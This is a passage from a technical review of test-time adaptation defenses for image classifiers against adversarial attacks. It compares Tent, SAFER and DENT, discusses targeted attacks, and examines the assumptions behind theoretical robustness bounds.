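| Ordinary network with Tent | 85.4% | 27.8% |
| Adversarially trained network, no adaptation | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Ordinary network with Tent and SAFER | 84.6% | 79.8% |

Tent raised accuracy when the stream was clean and lowered it when the stream contained attacked images. With half of the images attacked, its accuracy was 53.1%. Based on the figures in the table, it would have been about 56.6% if the clean and attacked halves had not affected each other, so the attacked images may have lowered accuracy by a few extra points.

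SAFER, Koziak and Guo's own defense, makes four blurred or otherwise filtered copies of each image, discards whichever of the five versions agrees least with the others, and averages the predictions for the rest. The filtering removes much of the attack, and simple JPEG compression brought Tent's accuracy to 75.8% with all images attacked. But Koziak and Guo report that SAFER's accuracy collapses when the attacker optimizes against the filtering, so its 79.8% applies only to attacks that don't take the filtering into account.

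Attackers can also try to make the model predict a particular wrong label. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, point out that earlier attacks of this kind also pulled similar, unaltered images in the batch toward that label, making it so frequent that a defender could easily notice. Their attack affects only chosen images, which makes it harder to detect, and they found that it works against existing defenses.

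### What the theorem assumes and the defenses lack

The guarantee of Montasser and colleagues holds against an attacker who knows everything about the learner, but only under conditions that none of the defenses meets, so these results do not contradict it.

The theorem assumes an exact solution, which requires stability at every point the attacker could have started from. DENT takes six steps on a small share of the network's parameters, and it optimizes for confidence instead of stability, though a network can be confident in a wrong answer. Palumbo and colleagues train for stability but check it only with gradient attacks, which can miss perturbations that change the answer.

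The theorem assumes a large batch, with as many test inputs as training examples. With 50,000 training examples, a batch of 128 and a class of VC dimension 10, the same proof bounds the number of mistakes at 18, or 14% of the batch. It gives no guarantee for a single image, as in RMC. For a network with millions of weights, the bound is uninformative at any of these batch sizes.

For an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8, the theorem's bound is twice the lowest robust error at radius 16. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a robust error of 24.7% at radius 8 without seeing the test batch. If no network can do better than that at radius 16, the bound is at least 49%, twice this network's error.

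Palumbo and colleagues tried to weaken the last condition. They prove a similar bound for a learner that may abstain, assuming only that some classifier has zero robust error at two thirds of the radius, but they acknowledge that the learner may then find no suitable classifier. It accepts only classifiers that are constant within the full radius r of every test input, as Montasser and colleagues require, and such a classifier is certain to exist only if some member of H is robust at 2r. The learner abstains on an input when the label changes within r/3 of it, so it never abstains on the batch once it has accepted a classifier. The option to abstain therefore adds nothing to the guarantee, although it helped in the experiments, where the networks were not stable everywhere.

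### Compared with more training data

Additional training data has produced larger gains than adapting to the test batch, and those gains hold against an attacker who can examine the finished network. On CIFAR-10, 500,000 web images added 8.4 points of accuracy under attack, and 20 million generated images added about 12. DENT added 1.1 points to the network of Carmon and colleagues, and only when the attacker could not choose the order of the images.

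Retraining after the batch arrives is the only test-time method with a comparable gain (8.8 points), but that result is on a much smaller network. The method also needs a full round of adversarial training for every batch.
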